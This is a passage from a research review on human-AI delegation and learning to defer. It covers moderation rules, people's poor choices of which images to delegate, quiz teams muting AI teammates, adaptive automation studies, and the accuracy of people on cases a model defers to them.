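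A stricter confidence threshold involves the same trade-off. The study compared the participants' rules with the model at its ordinary setting, not with a threshold that produced the same number of reports. On Wikipedia, a threshold might therefore have done as well with no human effort. The rules could add more on Reddit, because even a very strict threshold left the model's precision low there.

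Manual rules did well on Reddit because a few abusive words appeared almost only in toxic comments in that collection. Requiring a weak model to confirm these matches mostly means missing more toxic comments. For two such words, reporting every match would have earned a larger bonus than relying on the model. Lai and colleagues could see this because they had the correct label for every comment, which a moderator usually wouldn't have.

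On Reddit, people who saw the list of the model's top words had lower union precision than both people who wrote manual rules and people who saw only the model's predictions. The list ranked words by how often the model used them, not by how often it was right. On Wikipedia, most of the listed words were more precise as rules than the model alone, but on Reddit only six of the 15 were. Average precision on Reddit did not differ significantly between the versions, which suggests that a few broad rules caused the lower union precision.

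Lai and colleagues suspect that the list led participants to choose words such as a common swear word that Reddit users also put in harmless comments. That word alone can't explain why these participants did worse than those who saw only verdicts, because about 59% of each group chose it. Other frequent but unreliable words on the list probably contributed.

Participants working with Reddit comments did not seem to notice how much weaker the model was on them. They were about as confident in the model and in their own rules as those working with Wikipedia comments. Confidence in the rules averaged 3.7 overall on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the two sets of comments. Participants could write useful rules by searching for a word and reading some of the results, but this apparently did not show them how poorly the model performed on Reddit.

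### What "more engaged" meant

Lai and colleagues also report that people were more engaged when they wrote conditional delegation rules than when they wrote manual ones. They measured engagement by counting the rules people wrote and the actions the interface logged, such as searches and requests for random comments. People who could see the model's verdicts took more actions. The difference in rules was small, with an average of 10.6 in the manual version and 12.3 with global explanations.

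Part of the difference in actions may come from the interface. The versions with a model let participants filter comments by verdict, and the software logged each use of the filter. The manual version had no such filter.

More importantly, people took all of these actions while writing rules. Nobody reviewed the comments that the rules left out, so the experiment provides no evidence about how carefully a moderator would read them. Someone who has just worked hard on the rules might read the remaining comments closely, or might assume that the difficult part is over.

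### People delegate badly and the AI delegates well

A moderator who decides case by case whether to hand a comment to the model can read it first, so she doesn't have to predict which kinds of comment the model will handle well. Deciding this way would save little work in a comment queue, but it allows a direct test of whether people know when to hand a case to the model.

In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues ran this test with 449 crowdworkers and 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals. Participants had to choose the right label for each photograph from ten options. One group could also delegate photographs to an image-recognition network. They knew the network's overall accuracy but did not see its answers. They earned five cents for each correct label, whether they or the network provided it.

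The researchers also worked out what would happen if the network chose who classified each photograph. It kept a photograph if its confidence in its best answer was at least 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone, and passed the rest to people.

| Arrangement | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| People label everything | 71.7% |
| People choose what to hand to the AI | 74.0% |
| The AI labels everything | 77.0% |
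| The AI chooses what to defer to people | 87.0% |

People's accuracy rose by 2.4 points when they could delegate to the AI, but the gain was not statistically significant and they remained less accurate than the AI alone. When the AI chose which photographs to delegate, the team was ten points more accurate than the AI alone and close to the 89.9% it would have reached if every photograph had gone to whichever of the two classified it correctly. Only three of the 146 people paired with the AI in this way made the team worse than the AI alone. The exact threshold hardly mattered, since any value between 0.65 and 0.81 gave an accuracy above 84%.

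The 87.0%, however, is a calculation. The people in that condition labelled all 100 photographs, and Fügener and colleagues afterwards used their answers only for the ones the AI would have deferred. Because no one was given only the deferred photographs to label, the figure relies on the fixed-human premise, whereas the 74.0% comes from people who did share the work with the AI.

### Why people handed over the wrong cases

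The pattern of choices suggests that people delegated badly because they could not tell which photographs they would get wrong, rather than because they disliked using an AI or had no good strategy. On photographs that more than 70% of people could label correctly, the delegation rate fell steadily as the photographs got easier, from about 18% to about 2%. On all harder photographs, it stayed at about 18%.

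Fügener and colleagues tested these explanations on another 453 people, who rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group could delegate freely. The researchers advised a second group to delegate whenever their certainty was below 4. For a third group, the software applied this rule automatically.

| Group | Share handed to the AI | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
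| Strategy explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Strategy enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

People who heard the advice followed it and handed over more than twice as many photographs as the first group, which is hard to reconcile with a dislike of AI. Yet accuracy rose by only two or three points, to about the same level as the AI alone. People's certainty rose with their accuracy on easier photographs, but on hard ones it was almost unrelated to how many people got the photograph right. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lack metaknowledge, the ability to know what they know.

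People in the free-choice group had some sense of when they were likely to be right. Of the photographs they kept, they labelled 43% correctly when they were least certain and 87% when they were most certain. But a person who feels unsure also needs to know whether the AI is likely to do better. A rough calculation suggests that this was a problem too, because many of the photographs that made people unsure were also hard for the AI. If people in the enforced group were also right on 87% of the photographs they kept, the AI must have been right on only about 59% of those it received, well below its usual 77%.

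Feedback did not help either. In a third experiment, 141 people saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after every photograph, while 148 others did not. The first group delegated 12.4% of photographs and the second 12.0%, with accuracies of 54.4% and 53.4%. Both groups were much less accurate than participants in the earlier experiments. Fügener and colleagues say the low accuracy fits other reports of poor work on the same crowdsourcing site during the pandemic, so feedback may have made little difference partly because participants weren't trying very hard.

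### Better information helps, mostly in combination

Later experiments gave people information that might help them judge themselves and the AI. In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 240 people to decide whether individual Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, given their age, education, occupation and working hours. Participants first chose, for each of 12 Americans, whether to delegate the decision to an AI that was better at the task than they were. Afterwards they made all 12 estimates themselves.

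One group of participants could look up how income varied with each attribute, such as the share of people in an occupation who earned more than $50,000. A second group could look up how accurate the AI was for people with each attribute. A third group had both kinds of information, and a fourth had neither.

Information about incomes alone raised team accuracy by 1.7 percentage points over the group with no information, and information about the AI alone raised it by 2.5 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both kinds together raised it by a statistically significant 7.2 points. People given both did not delegate significantly more cases than the group with no information, so Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to better choices of which cases to delegate rather than more frequent use of a superior AI. They suggest that income data helped people assess themselves,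 that accuracy data helped them assess the AI, and that choosing well requires both assessments. The combined information also made the task more mentally demanding.

Each kind of information also changed how often people delegated. Those who saw only the income data felt more capable and delegated about 1.8 fewer of the 12 cases than those who saw only the AI's accuracy. A site that wants its moderators to use a model more could therefore show them the model's success rate, but they might hand over more comments without choosing them any better.

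*Enhancing AI Use* found a similar pattern with photographs. Some participants saw how certain the AI was before they chose whether to delegate, some saw afterwards whether it had been right, and others saw both or neither. In the 56,000 choices reported in the study's supplement, people delegated 19.5% of the time when they saw neither, 25.0% when they saw only the AI's certainty, 17.5% when they saw only the outcome, and 29.2% when they saw both. The share of choices that the researchers counted as effective delegation rose from 6.9% with neither to 9.6% with both, but was below 6.9% with only the outcome.

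People can use the AI's certainty to judge what to expect from it on a particular photograph, and the outcome to check whether that expectation was justified. Learning from the combination took time, as the extra benefit of having both was not statistically significant in the first 50 photographs but was in the second 50. This may also help explain why Fügener and colleagues' feedback had no effect, since their participants saw the AI fail without any sign of which failures they could have expected.

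General knowledge about AI seems to matter less than judging the particular system correctly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people were much more likely to delegate if they believed the AI would be accurate, while AI literacy had no reliable effect on how much they delegated. A review, *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), describes an earlier finding that AI-literate users delegate in line with their own assessments. The two findings are compatible because the second is about whether people follow their assessments, not how much they delegate. But following their assessments is not enough for people to delegate well. Fügener and colleagues' participants also did so, and their assessments were often wrong.

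### Experts deciding when an AI may answer

Crowdworkers have little experience with the AI they use and little at stake. *AI, Take the Wheel* studied 23 experienced quiz players, who had more of both. They competed in nine teams across two tournaments, alongside 16 AI agents that ran on older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In the part of the game that tested delegation, a moderator read a question with gradually easier clues, and any player, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer. A correct answer earned ten points, but a wrong one could lose five and shut the whole team out of the question, so an overconfident AI could badly hurt its team. One agent interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to silence the agent.

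Between questions, a team could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game. An active teammate could answer without anyone checking first. The researchers recorded 387 of these decisions and estimated how many points each team would have scored with other choices. Eight of the nine teams did better by muting than they would have by leaving their AI teammates active throughout. The ninth, a strong human team, muted too readily and lost points its AI teammates would have won. Together, the teams achieved 79% of the largest gain possible with advance knowledge of every question and AI answer.

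The teams were much worse at timing. Only 9% of mutings came at the best moment, while 73% came too late, often after the AI had lost the team points, and 18% came too early, by almost ten questions on average. An agent's recent accuracy was the most reliable predictor of whether a team muted it. Teams also muted agents up to 30% more often on topics where AI was weak, such as music and spatial reasoning, and let them answer on literature and military history.

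The paper acknowledges that these estimates are uncertain, because when an AI interrupts early and gets a question wrong, no one can know whether a human teammate would have answered it correctly later. The question writers also set out to expose known weaknesses of AI, which may have made those weaknesses easier for players to spot than they would be at work.

The quiz players did much better than the people labelling photographs, perhaps partly because they faced a different type of decision. A team choosing whether to mute an agent has to judge how well it does on a kind of question, and has just watched it answer several, whereas a person deciding whether to delegate a difficult photograph has to judge their own chance of being right on that photograph. The experiment by Spitzer and colleagues fits this explanation, because the information that helped was about accuracy on groups of similar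 cases. But the studies differ in too many other ways, including expertise and motivation, to show whether the explanation is right. If it is, that is a reason to use written rules, since a rule is also a judgment about a kind of case. *AI, Take the Wheel* recommends letting people switch an AI on or off by topic or difficulty, which would be a simple form of conditional delegation.

### Written rules or a learned policy?

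An organisation that wants to divide its cases in advance can either ask its staff for rules or train a policy on their past decisions.

| | Rules written by people | Policy learned from data |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Staff can read, add or delete each rule | Staff set penalties or limits, and training determines the dividing line |
| Data needed | None to write a rule, but labelled cases to check it | Labelled cases, usually with examples of people's decisions |
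| Upkeep | Revise the rules when language or the model changes | Collect new decisions and retrain |
| New kinds of case | Usually fall outside the rules | May receive a confident but wrong assignment |

The advantage in control lies partly in how the tools feel to use. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) had people build their own content filters by labelling examples, writing rules or writing instructions for a large language model. Rules gave them a stronger sense of transparency and control than instructions did. But when people had a clear intuition that they couldn't define, they preferred to label examples. A moderator may recognise an in-joke without being able to write a rule that separates it from an insult, and a learned policy can use her decisions even if she can't explain them.

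Choosing which cases to hand to a model also lets people protect particular groups. Moderators who knew about the gap in false alarms that Mozannar and Sontag found for tweets in African-American English could refuse to trust the model on those tweets, although they would need a way to identify them. Lai and colleagues see this as a possible benefit of conditional delegation, but they warn that rules can also introduce their writers' biases.

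Rules need much less data at the start. The crowdworkers wrote theirs in about ten minutes without a single labelled comment, while Cho and Sun's method needed thousands of expert evaluations before it would automate a quarter of the financial questions. However, Cho and Sun could guarantee an error limit, whereas the crowdworkers could not tell that the model was worse on Reddit. A site could partly address this by having a moderator check a random sample of 100 reports from each rule. If 90 were correct, the rule's true precision would probably be between about 83% and 95%. Ten rules would take 1,000 checks, which is a lot of work for volunteers but would catch a really bad rule.

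A simple learned policy can also work with little data. The AI in the photograph experiment needed only its own confidence scores and people's average accuracy. This was enough because its confidence scores were informative and people did well on many of the photographs that were difficult for the AI.

Upkeep is harder to compare, because Lai and colleagues tested their rules only once. Reddit moderators often revise their AutoModerator rules, and in interviews cited by Lai and colleagues, moderators reported lacking good tools for checking how well the rules were working. Conditional delegation rules may also need revising when the model changes. People write a rule for "you" because they trust how a particular model handles that word, so a new version of the model could make the rule unsafe even if users' language stayed the same. A new version could also make a learned policy unsafe, but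 an organisation that has kept collecting suitable decisions can retrain the policy without asking anyone to rethink a list of words.

Distribution shift affects the two approaches differently. If users invent a new insult, no existing keyword will match a comment containing only that word. A system with manual review sends the comment to a person, but under the arrangement that Lai and colleagues tested, it stays up. Keywords offer no protection when a familiar word appears in an unfamiliar setting, as with the swear word that was a good rule on Wikipedia and a poor one on Reddit.

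Confidence-based policies can sometimes still work when the data change. When Fügener and colleagues repeated their experiment with low-resolution photographs, the network's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%, while people working alone got 48% right. Letting the network defer the cases it was least confident about still raised team accuracy to about 63% at the best threshold, and almost any threshold beat both the network and the people working alone. The network's confidence was still a useful guide to which photographs it could handle, whereas the comment model's confidence was a poor guide on Reddit. An organisation can't know in advance which situation it will face, so it needs some labelled cases from the new setting whichever approach it takes.

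Lai and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by setting conditions on both the comment and the model's output. A moderator might let the model decide comments about gaming only when its confidence exceeds a threshold learned from data, and decide the rest herself. The rules can also be written policies instead of keywords. In *DelegationBench* (2026), three language models had to decide whether an AI agent should act or ask a person first. When a written policy determined the right choice, their accuracy ranged from 97.3% to 100%, averaged across cases where the agent should act and cases where it should ask. All six of their errors were unnecessary questions.

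A moderator could then write a rule such as "leave any comment that refers to an earlier thread to me", which no list of words could express. The rule would use her private knowledge without making her review every comment, and it would send her the veiled threat that a confidence threshold would have left to the model. Accuracy in *DelegationBench* measures only whether the models followed a policy, so the moderator would still have to be right about which comments she judges better than the model does. The benchmark also found that models can be more cautious when someone asks them for a decision than when they are carrying out a task, so a site would need to test such a rule on live comments.

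## How does deferral compare with earlier adaptive automation?

Written rules and learned policies both divide a queue by the kind of case. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have been developing adaptive automation since the 1970s. In this approach, the same task can instead pass back and forth between a person and a machine as conditions change. Most of this research is about pilots and other operators of complex equipment. It matters for deferral because it measures how people perform once automation has taken over part of their job, whereas most work on learning to defer treats human performance as fixed.

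### Who does what, and when

Designers have traditionally assigned each part of a job permanently to either a person or a machine. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation: Sharing and Trading of Control*, argues that this can go wrong even when the person is better at the task, because people get tired and may struggle under time pressure. Designers therefore need to consider when each should do a task as well as which is better at it. Airline pilots, for example, usually handle both direction and altitude during take-off, may leave altitude to the automation during the climb, and often hand over both while cruising.

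O'Hara and Higgins define adaptive automation as changing how much the automation does in real time as the situation changes. The usual aim is to keep the operator's workload moderate. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* points out that too little work can be as harmful as too much, because people's attention slips. An adaptive system should therefore give work back to operators in quiet periods as well as relieve them in busy ones.

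Researchers have tried several kinds of trigger for these changes:

- An event, such as the start of an attack on an aircraft. This is simple to build, but it ignores how well the operator is coping.
- The operator's performance. Software scores the operator and changes the automation if the score falls below a threshold, by which time performance has already dropped.
- The operator's workload or physical state, which sensors can estimate from signals such as brain activity and heart rate. These may give an earlier warning, but they fluctuate so quickly that the automation could keep switching on and off.
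- A schedule, with changes at fixed times. O'Hara and Higgins don't count this as adaptive, because a schedule could take help away just as the operator's workload rises.

In adaptable automation, the operator changes how work is divided with the machine. The people who chose which photographs to hand to an AI were using something similar, as were the quiz teams that muted their AI teammates. Adaptable automation leaves operators in control but gives them another task, often when they are busiest. Inagaki quotes the engineer William Rouse's objection that anyone with enough spare attention to instruct an aid could probably do the task with little or no help.

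Experiments have found both advantages and drawbacks to letting people control the automation themselves. O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment by Kidwell and colleagues in which people supervised several vehicles. People performed better and felt more confident when they controlled the automation than when their performance triggered it, but their workload was higher. Inagaki describes a study by Harris, Hancock and Arthur, which found that tired people were less likely to switch automation on, even when they were supposed to use it.

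### Ten minutes of manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a short period of manual work would help people notice when automation failed. Participants spent three 30-minute sessions in a flight simulation, where they did tracking and fuel-management tasks by hand while monitoring an automated engine-status task for failures.

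All groups were poor at detecting the failures during their first 40 minutes with the automation. In the middle of the second session, the researchers gave the engine task back to some participants for ten minutes. In one group, everyone got the task back because the researchers assumed that monitoring would have become poor by then. In another, only people whose monitoring had fallen short of a set standard got it back. The task stayed automated throughout for the control groups.

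Once the automation resumed, both adaptive groups detected significantly more of its failures. O'Hara and Higgins put the improvement at about 66%. This is probably a relative increase, in which case a group that had caught 30% of failures would now catch about 50%, so people could still have missed many of them.

It isn't clear why the ten minutes of manual work helped. Doing the engine task may have reminded people what to look for, or the change may have broken the monotony. The control groups had no comparable break, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. What triggered the switch doesn't seem to have been critical, since people improved even in the group where everyone took over at the same time. An organisation might get much of the benefit from a regular period of manual work, without measuring anyone's performance.

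### Help for those who are struggling

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, moved work in the opposite direction, from the person to the machine. Sixteen young adults supervised a drone and a ground robot in simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions. They had to identify targets the drone found, decide what to do when the robot stopped, respond to their own radio call sign and notice when an icon on a map moved. An automated aid could identify the targets for them, but they still had to monitor its results and use them in planning.

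Each participant did four missions without the aid and four in each of two aided conditions. In the static condition, the aid always came on halfway through the mission. In the adaptive condition, it came on halfway through only if the participant had noticed fewer than two of the four map changes so far. The table shows results for the second half of each mission, except for workload, which participants rated at the end.

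| | No aid | Static aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, from 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

People noticed about 35% more map changes with the adaptive aid than with the static one. (The paper also gives this gain as 54%, which doesn't match its own percentages.) They also reported less work and responded to more of their radio calls. The two aided conditions did not differ statistically significantly on the questions.

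However, it is hard to credit these gains to adaptation. The aid came on in 60 of the 64 missions in the adaptive condition, including every mission with a high task load. In those 60 missions, participants received the same aid at the same point as in the static condition. The statistical results also stayed the same when the researchers left out the participants who hadn't received the aid. With only 16 participants, the difference between the two conditions may partly be due to chance.

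The benefit of having either aid is much clearer. People did better at the rest of their work when they no longer had to identify targets. This is promising for deferral, because a moderator who no longer has to read 800 easy comments might also have more attention for the other 200. But the experiment did not measure whether people noticed the aid's mistakes, which was the main concern of the 1996 experiment.

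The two papers also use their terms differently. The 1996 paper classed a change made at the same moment for everyone as one kind of adaptive allocation, while the 2009 paper used it as the static condition for comparison with adaptation. Readers therefore need to check what a study compared before relying on a claim that adaptive automation works.

### What the wider evidence supports

O'Hara and Higgins concluded that adaptive automation generally improves performance. But many of the experiments they reviewed compared it only with fully manual work, so the benefit may have come from automation of any kind. Most participants were students using simplified simulations, and they may behave differently from trained operators.

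Changes in automation can also be disruptive. In an experiment by Di Nocera and colleagues, switching between manual and automatic help in either direction interrupted people playing Tetris. Reinerman-Jones and colleagues found that such switches hurt performance when people were already busy. The switches in the Tetris experiment followed a schedule, so better timing might have reduced the disruption.

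*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 studies from 2000 to 2025. The table shows the average benefit of adaptive automation in standard deviations (Hedges' g), counting lower workload as a benefit.

| Outcome | Average benefit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

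Johnson also found that triggers based on the operator's state had the largest effects, while triggers based on performance had the smallest and least consistent effects. An operator may feel able to recover from a small error and resent a system that takes over immediately.

These averages need some caution, particularly for workload, because Johnson combined comparisons with manual work and comparisons with static automation. O'Hara and Higgins expect adaptive automation to mean less work than doing everything by hand but more than static automation, since operators have to keep track of the changes. The 2009 experiment found that adaptive automation meant less work than static automation, but it is weak evidence for the reasons above.

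There is even less evidence on whether adaptive automation helps people notice failures. O'Hara and Higgins found only one direct test, the 1996 experiment. Johnson's search missed it because it began with studies from 2000, and the figure for safety combines responses to failures with scores for general awareness. A direct test matters because O'Hara and Higgins describe an analysis of 18 experiments in which more automation improved routine performance but made performance worse when the automation failed. O'Hara and Higgins suggest that adaptive automation could reduce this problem by regularly giving operators experience of doing more themselves.

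Adaptive automation has also been slow to reach practice. The nuclear systems that O'Hara and Higgins found all relied on an operator to make the change. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reviewed methods for dividing work between people and machines in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us ...?* They cite an earlier assessment that the agency's guidance did not adequately cover triggers or changes in operators' roles.

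### How deferral differs

The table compares typical adaptive automation with the deferral of comments under a fixed policy.

| | Adaptive automation | Deferral |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a handover | An event, or the operator's performance, workload or physical state | Something about the case, such as the model's confidence or a keyword |
| What changes hands | A continuing task, or part of one | The decision on one case |
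| What the person sees of the automated work | Often the same displays, with a duty to notice failures | Usually nothing |
| How long a handover lasts | Usually minutes or longer | One case |

In *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program*, Morrison (1993) distinguishes three ways an adaptive system can hand over work. It can transfer a whole task, transfer part of it, or change how the pilot does it, for example by replacing manual controls with voice commands. Inagaki describes a widely used ten-level scale on which the computer offers no help at level 1 and acts entirely on its own at level 10. Deferral without advice uses level 1 for the deferred comments and level 10 for the automated ones.

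Because each comment is a separate decision, deferral may avoid some of the drawbacks of switching control. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2013) argues that these drawbacks make repeatedly switching a task between manual and automatic control a poor long-term strategy. A pilot who takes over an aircraft has to work out what the autopilot was doing, but a moderator can usually judge a new comment without knowing what the model decided about the previous one, unless both are in the same thread. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) similarly distinguishes learning to defer, which usually assigns separate predictions, from longer collaborations in which control can shift repeatedly as a task progresses.

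A fixed deferral policy is adaptive only in a limited sense, because it responds to the case and not to changes in the operator. If the moderator starts missing abusive comments after reading 150 of her 200, a system with a performance trigger could give her fewer comments for a while or suggest a break. A fixed policy would still send her the other 50, as if she were fresh. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) proposes a policy that accounts for a person's accumulated workload, which brings deferral closer to adaptive automation.

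Adapting to the moderator would, however, require the model to decide comments that it would normally defer. If the site raised coverage from 80% to 85% while she was tired, the model would decide 50 more comments in every 1,000. This would improve accuracy only if her accuracy on those comments had fallen below the model's. Otherwise the site would do better to find another moderator or let the comments wait.

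### Practice on an unrepresentative part of the job

In the 1996 experiment, monitoring improved after people spent ten minutes doing the task that was otherwise automated. Deferral gives people much less of this kind of practice. The moderator makes keep-or-remove decisions all day, but only about comments that the policy selects for her, so she rarely sees the ordinary comments that the model decides. This might weaken the benefit, but this is an inference because the experiment did not involve deferral.

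If the inference is right, the moderator's steady work on in-jokes and veiled threats may not prepare her to notice that the model has started removing harmless comments about gaming. She might also be out of practice if the model failed completely and she had to handle the whole queue. But she keeps making decisions, which should preserve more skill than watching a machine make them.

Research on adaptive automation offers little evidence about how much skill people would lose. None of the studies in Johnson's analysis measured skills over the long term. In two of them, people did the task by hand after using the automation. In one of these, people who had used adaptive automation did about as well as those who had used static automation. The other suggested a slight decline.

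Some designers of highly automated systems still plan for manual practice. When O'Hara and Higgins visited the reactor company NuScale in 2016, it intended to have operators periodically do normally automated tasks by hand. A comment site could do the same by giving each moderator the undivided queue for a short period every week. This would take more time than reviewing only deferred comments, but moderators would practice on the mix of cases they would face if the model were unavailable.

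### Checking the cases that nobody sees

People in the 1996 experiment missed many failures even though they were supposed to be looking for them. Under deferral, nobody may be looking, and the comments sent to the moderator contain no direct evidence about the model's errors. Users might appeal a wrongful removal or report abuse that the model left up, but a site can't count on them to do so. This second inference, which follows from how deferral divides the work, suggests that a site should regularly review a sample of the cases the model decided.

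Suppose the site receives 1,000 comments a day and randomly selects 100 of the 800 automated ones for review. The sample will contain about three errors on average. Reviewing it corrects only those three, so its main purpose is to measure the model's error rate. If that rate doubled, a day's sample would contain about six errors, which could easily be chance. Over five days, the site would expect about 30 errors instead of 15, a change that is much easier to see. Even an error limit that experts established before deployment needs this kind of check, because new cases may stop resembling the ones the experts tested.

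The site can also review more of the cases where errors are likely, provided that it adjusts the totals. Suppose the model was very confident about 700 of the automated comments and only just confident enough to decide the other 100. The site reviews 50 from each group and finds one error in the first and five in the second. The estimated number of errors is then

(700 × 1/50) + (100 × 5/50) = 14 + 10 = 24

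This is 3% of the 800 comments. Dividing the six errors by the 100 reviewed comments would give 6%, which is too high because the sample has a larger share of borderline comments than the full set.

The reviewer's mistakes are a bigger problem. In the earlier example, the model gets 97% of the comments it decides right, and the moderator would get 90% of the same comments right. If their errors are independent, she will disagree with the model on about 12 of 100 randomly chosen comments, but the model will be wrong on fewer than three of those 12. Counting every disagreement as a model error would therefore make the model's error rate look about four times as high as it is. To avoid this, a second person should check the disagreements without knowing which decision was the model's. This check will still miss errors that the model and the moderator both make.

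The site could mix the sampled comments into the moderator's ordinary queue without marking them or showing the model's decisions. She would then judge them independently and get some practice on ordinary comments. The site could also use her answers to measure her accuracy on cases that the policy never defers, which it needs to know if it wants to retrain the policy. Sampling 100 comments a day would increase her workload by half. Sampling 20 a day would increase it by only a tenth, but the site would need five days to collect 100 comments, so it would be slower to notice a change in the model's error rate.

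## Do people perform better on the cases a model selects for them?

The drone experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues suggests that people do the rest of their work better when automation takes over part of it. With deferral, people keep doing the same task, but only on cases a model has selected. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people were much more accurate on deferred images than other people were on random ones.

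People could perform better on deferred cases for two reasons. A selection effect means that these cases suit people better than the average case does. An engagement effect means that people judge the same case better when the model defers it to them, for example because they pay more attention. Only the selection effect is compatible with the fixed-human premise.

### Twenty distorted images each

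Hemmer and colleagues used 1,200 photographs of 16 kinds of object, such as airplanes, bears and boats. Visual noise made the photographs hard for both people and the model. The system followed the method of Raghu and colleagues, so it deferred an image to a person if people seemed more likely than the model to classify it correctly. The researchers kept 240 images for testing.

They recruited 210 people online and kept 196, mostly excluding those who had failed an attention or comprehension check. Each person classified 20 images in one of three randomly assigned groups:

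- The first group received images that the model had deferred, and knew that an AI was choosing which images to pass on. These participants also saw five extra images with a note that the AI had already labelled them.
- The second group also received deferred images, but the instructions did not mention the deferral.
- The control group received random images from the whole test set.

Afterwards, participants rated their satisfaction with the task and their self-efficacy, which is a person's belief in their own ability to do something.

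| | Deferred images, told | Deferred images, not told | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |
| Self-efficacy, from 1 to 7 | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |

Both groups given deferred images scored significantly higher than the control group on all three measures. The two groups did not differ significantly from each other, so knowing about the deferral can't explain most of the gain. Other experiments vary what people are told about the deferral more thoroughly.

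The model alone was right on 60% of the deferred images and 75.8% of the whole test set. Combining its answers on the automated images with the first group's answers on the deferred ones gives a team accuracy of 80.0%. This is complementary performance, since the team is more accurate than both the model alone and the control group.

### Where the extra four points came from

These figures also reveal how many images the model deferred. The team and the model alone give the same answers on the automated images, so any difference between them must come from the deferred ones:

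team accuracy − model accuracy = deferred share × (human accuracy − model accuracy, both on deferred images)

The left side is 80.0 − 75.8, or about 4.2 points, and the difference in brackets is 84.5 − 60, or 24.5 points. The deferred share is therefore 4.2 / 24.5, or about 17%, which is roughly 41 of the 240 test images. The model decided the other 83% and was right on about 79% of them.

All of the team's gain came from the deferred images, about a sixth of the total. If people had been only as accurate on those images as the control group was on random ones, the team would have gained 0.17 × (67.1 − 60), or about 1.2 points. The other three points came from people being 17 points more accurate on deferred images than on random ones. Whether an organisation can expect a similar gain depends largely on what caused that difference.

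### Suitable images or greater effort?

Hemmer and colleagues argue that deferral improves people's accuracy by increasing their self-efficacy. They base this on research about supervisors who delegate work to employees. But they also conclude that the benefits came from the change in the task, not from people's knowledge of the deferral.

The change in the task could explain the whole difference in accuracy, even if people made no extra effort. The policy selected images partly because a network predicted that people would get them right. Suppose both groups were equally likely to classify any given image correctly. The control group would then have been about 84% accurate on the 17% of its images that the model would have deferred. To average 67.1% overall, it would have needed about 64% on the rest, which is quite plausible.

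In the photograph experiment by Fügener and colleagues, participants labelled every photograph rather than working through a queue of deferred ones, so the ten-point gain over the AI came from selection alone.

The self-efficacy result doesn't settle the matter either, because participants answered the self-efficacy questions after classifying all 20 images. Nobody told them which answers were correct, but people who have just recognised most of the objects have good reason to feel capable. The easier images could have raised both accuracy and self-efficacy without either affecting the other.

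Hemmer and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference statistically passes through another variable. It can't establish that self-efficacy came first. People correctly classified about 3.4 more images out of 20 when they received deferred images, and only about half an image of that gain passed through self-efficacy, even if the estimate is taken at face value.

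By contrast, self-efficacy mediated almost all of the difference in satisfaction. This is less surprising given that one of the three satisfaction questions was about how satisfied people were with their own performance. The other two were about how much they had learned and how much they had enjoyed the task.

The higher satisfaction is still encouraging for organisations that worry about leaving people with unpleasant work, but it may depend on a policy that sends people images they find easy. A policy based only on the model's uncertainty could send them the blurriest images, which might make the work more frustrating.

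The experiment also did not test some ways deferral could affect engagement. Everyone classified 20 images, so having the model handle the other images did not give anyone more time for each one. The session lasted about ten minutes, which is too short to show how people would feel about this work after a month. None of the outcome measures was a direct measure of effort, such as the time people spent on each image.

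### Comparing people on the same images

To separate selection from engagement, researchers need to compare how accurately people judge the same images in different queues. The total difference in accuracy is then the sum of two parts:

selection effect = control group's accuracy on deferred images − control group's accuracy on all images

engagement effect = deferral group's accuracy on deferred images − control group's accuracy on deferred images

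The published results omit only the control group's accuracy on deferred images. If that accuracy was 84%, selection explains essentially all of the difference. If it was 76%, selection explains about nine points and engagement about eight.

The experiment may already have produced enough data for a rough answer. The control group's images came from the whole test set, so each participant should have seen three or four that the model would have deferred. With about 65 people in the group, that gives roughly 220 judgments. Comparing these judgments with the other groups' would probably reveal an engagement effect of eight points, but could easily miss an effect of two or three points.

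A new experiment could do better by showing everyone the same ten deferred images at the same points in the session. In between, one group would see an ordinary mixture of images and the other would see only deferred images. Recording the time spent on each image would help distinguish greater effort from other effects of the queue, such as different expectations about what comes next. To test whether self-efficacy improves accuracy, the researchers would also need to vary self-efficacy independently, perhaps by giving some people, chosen at random, more encouragement.

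The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues comes closer to this design. They first measured people's accuracy when they saw the model's probability and had to judge every statement themselves. From this they predicted the accuracy of five designs, two of which automated some of the judgments, and then tested all five. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy, and no difference was statistically significant at the 1% level.

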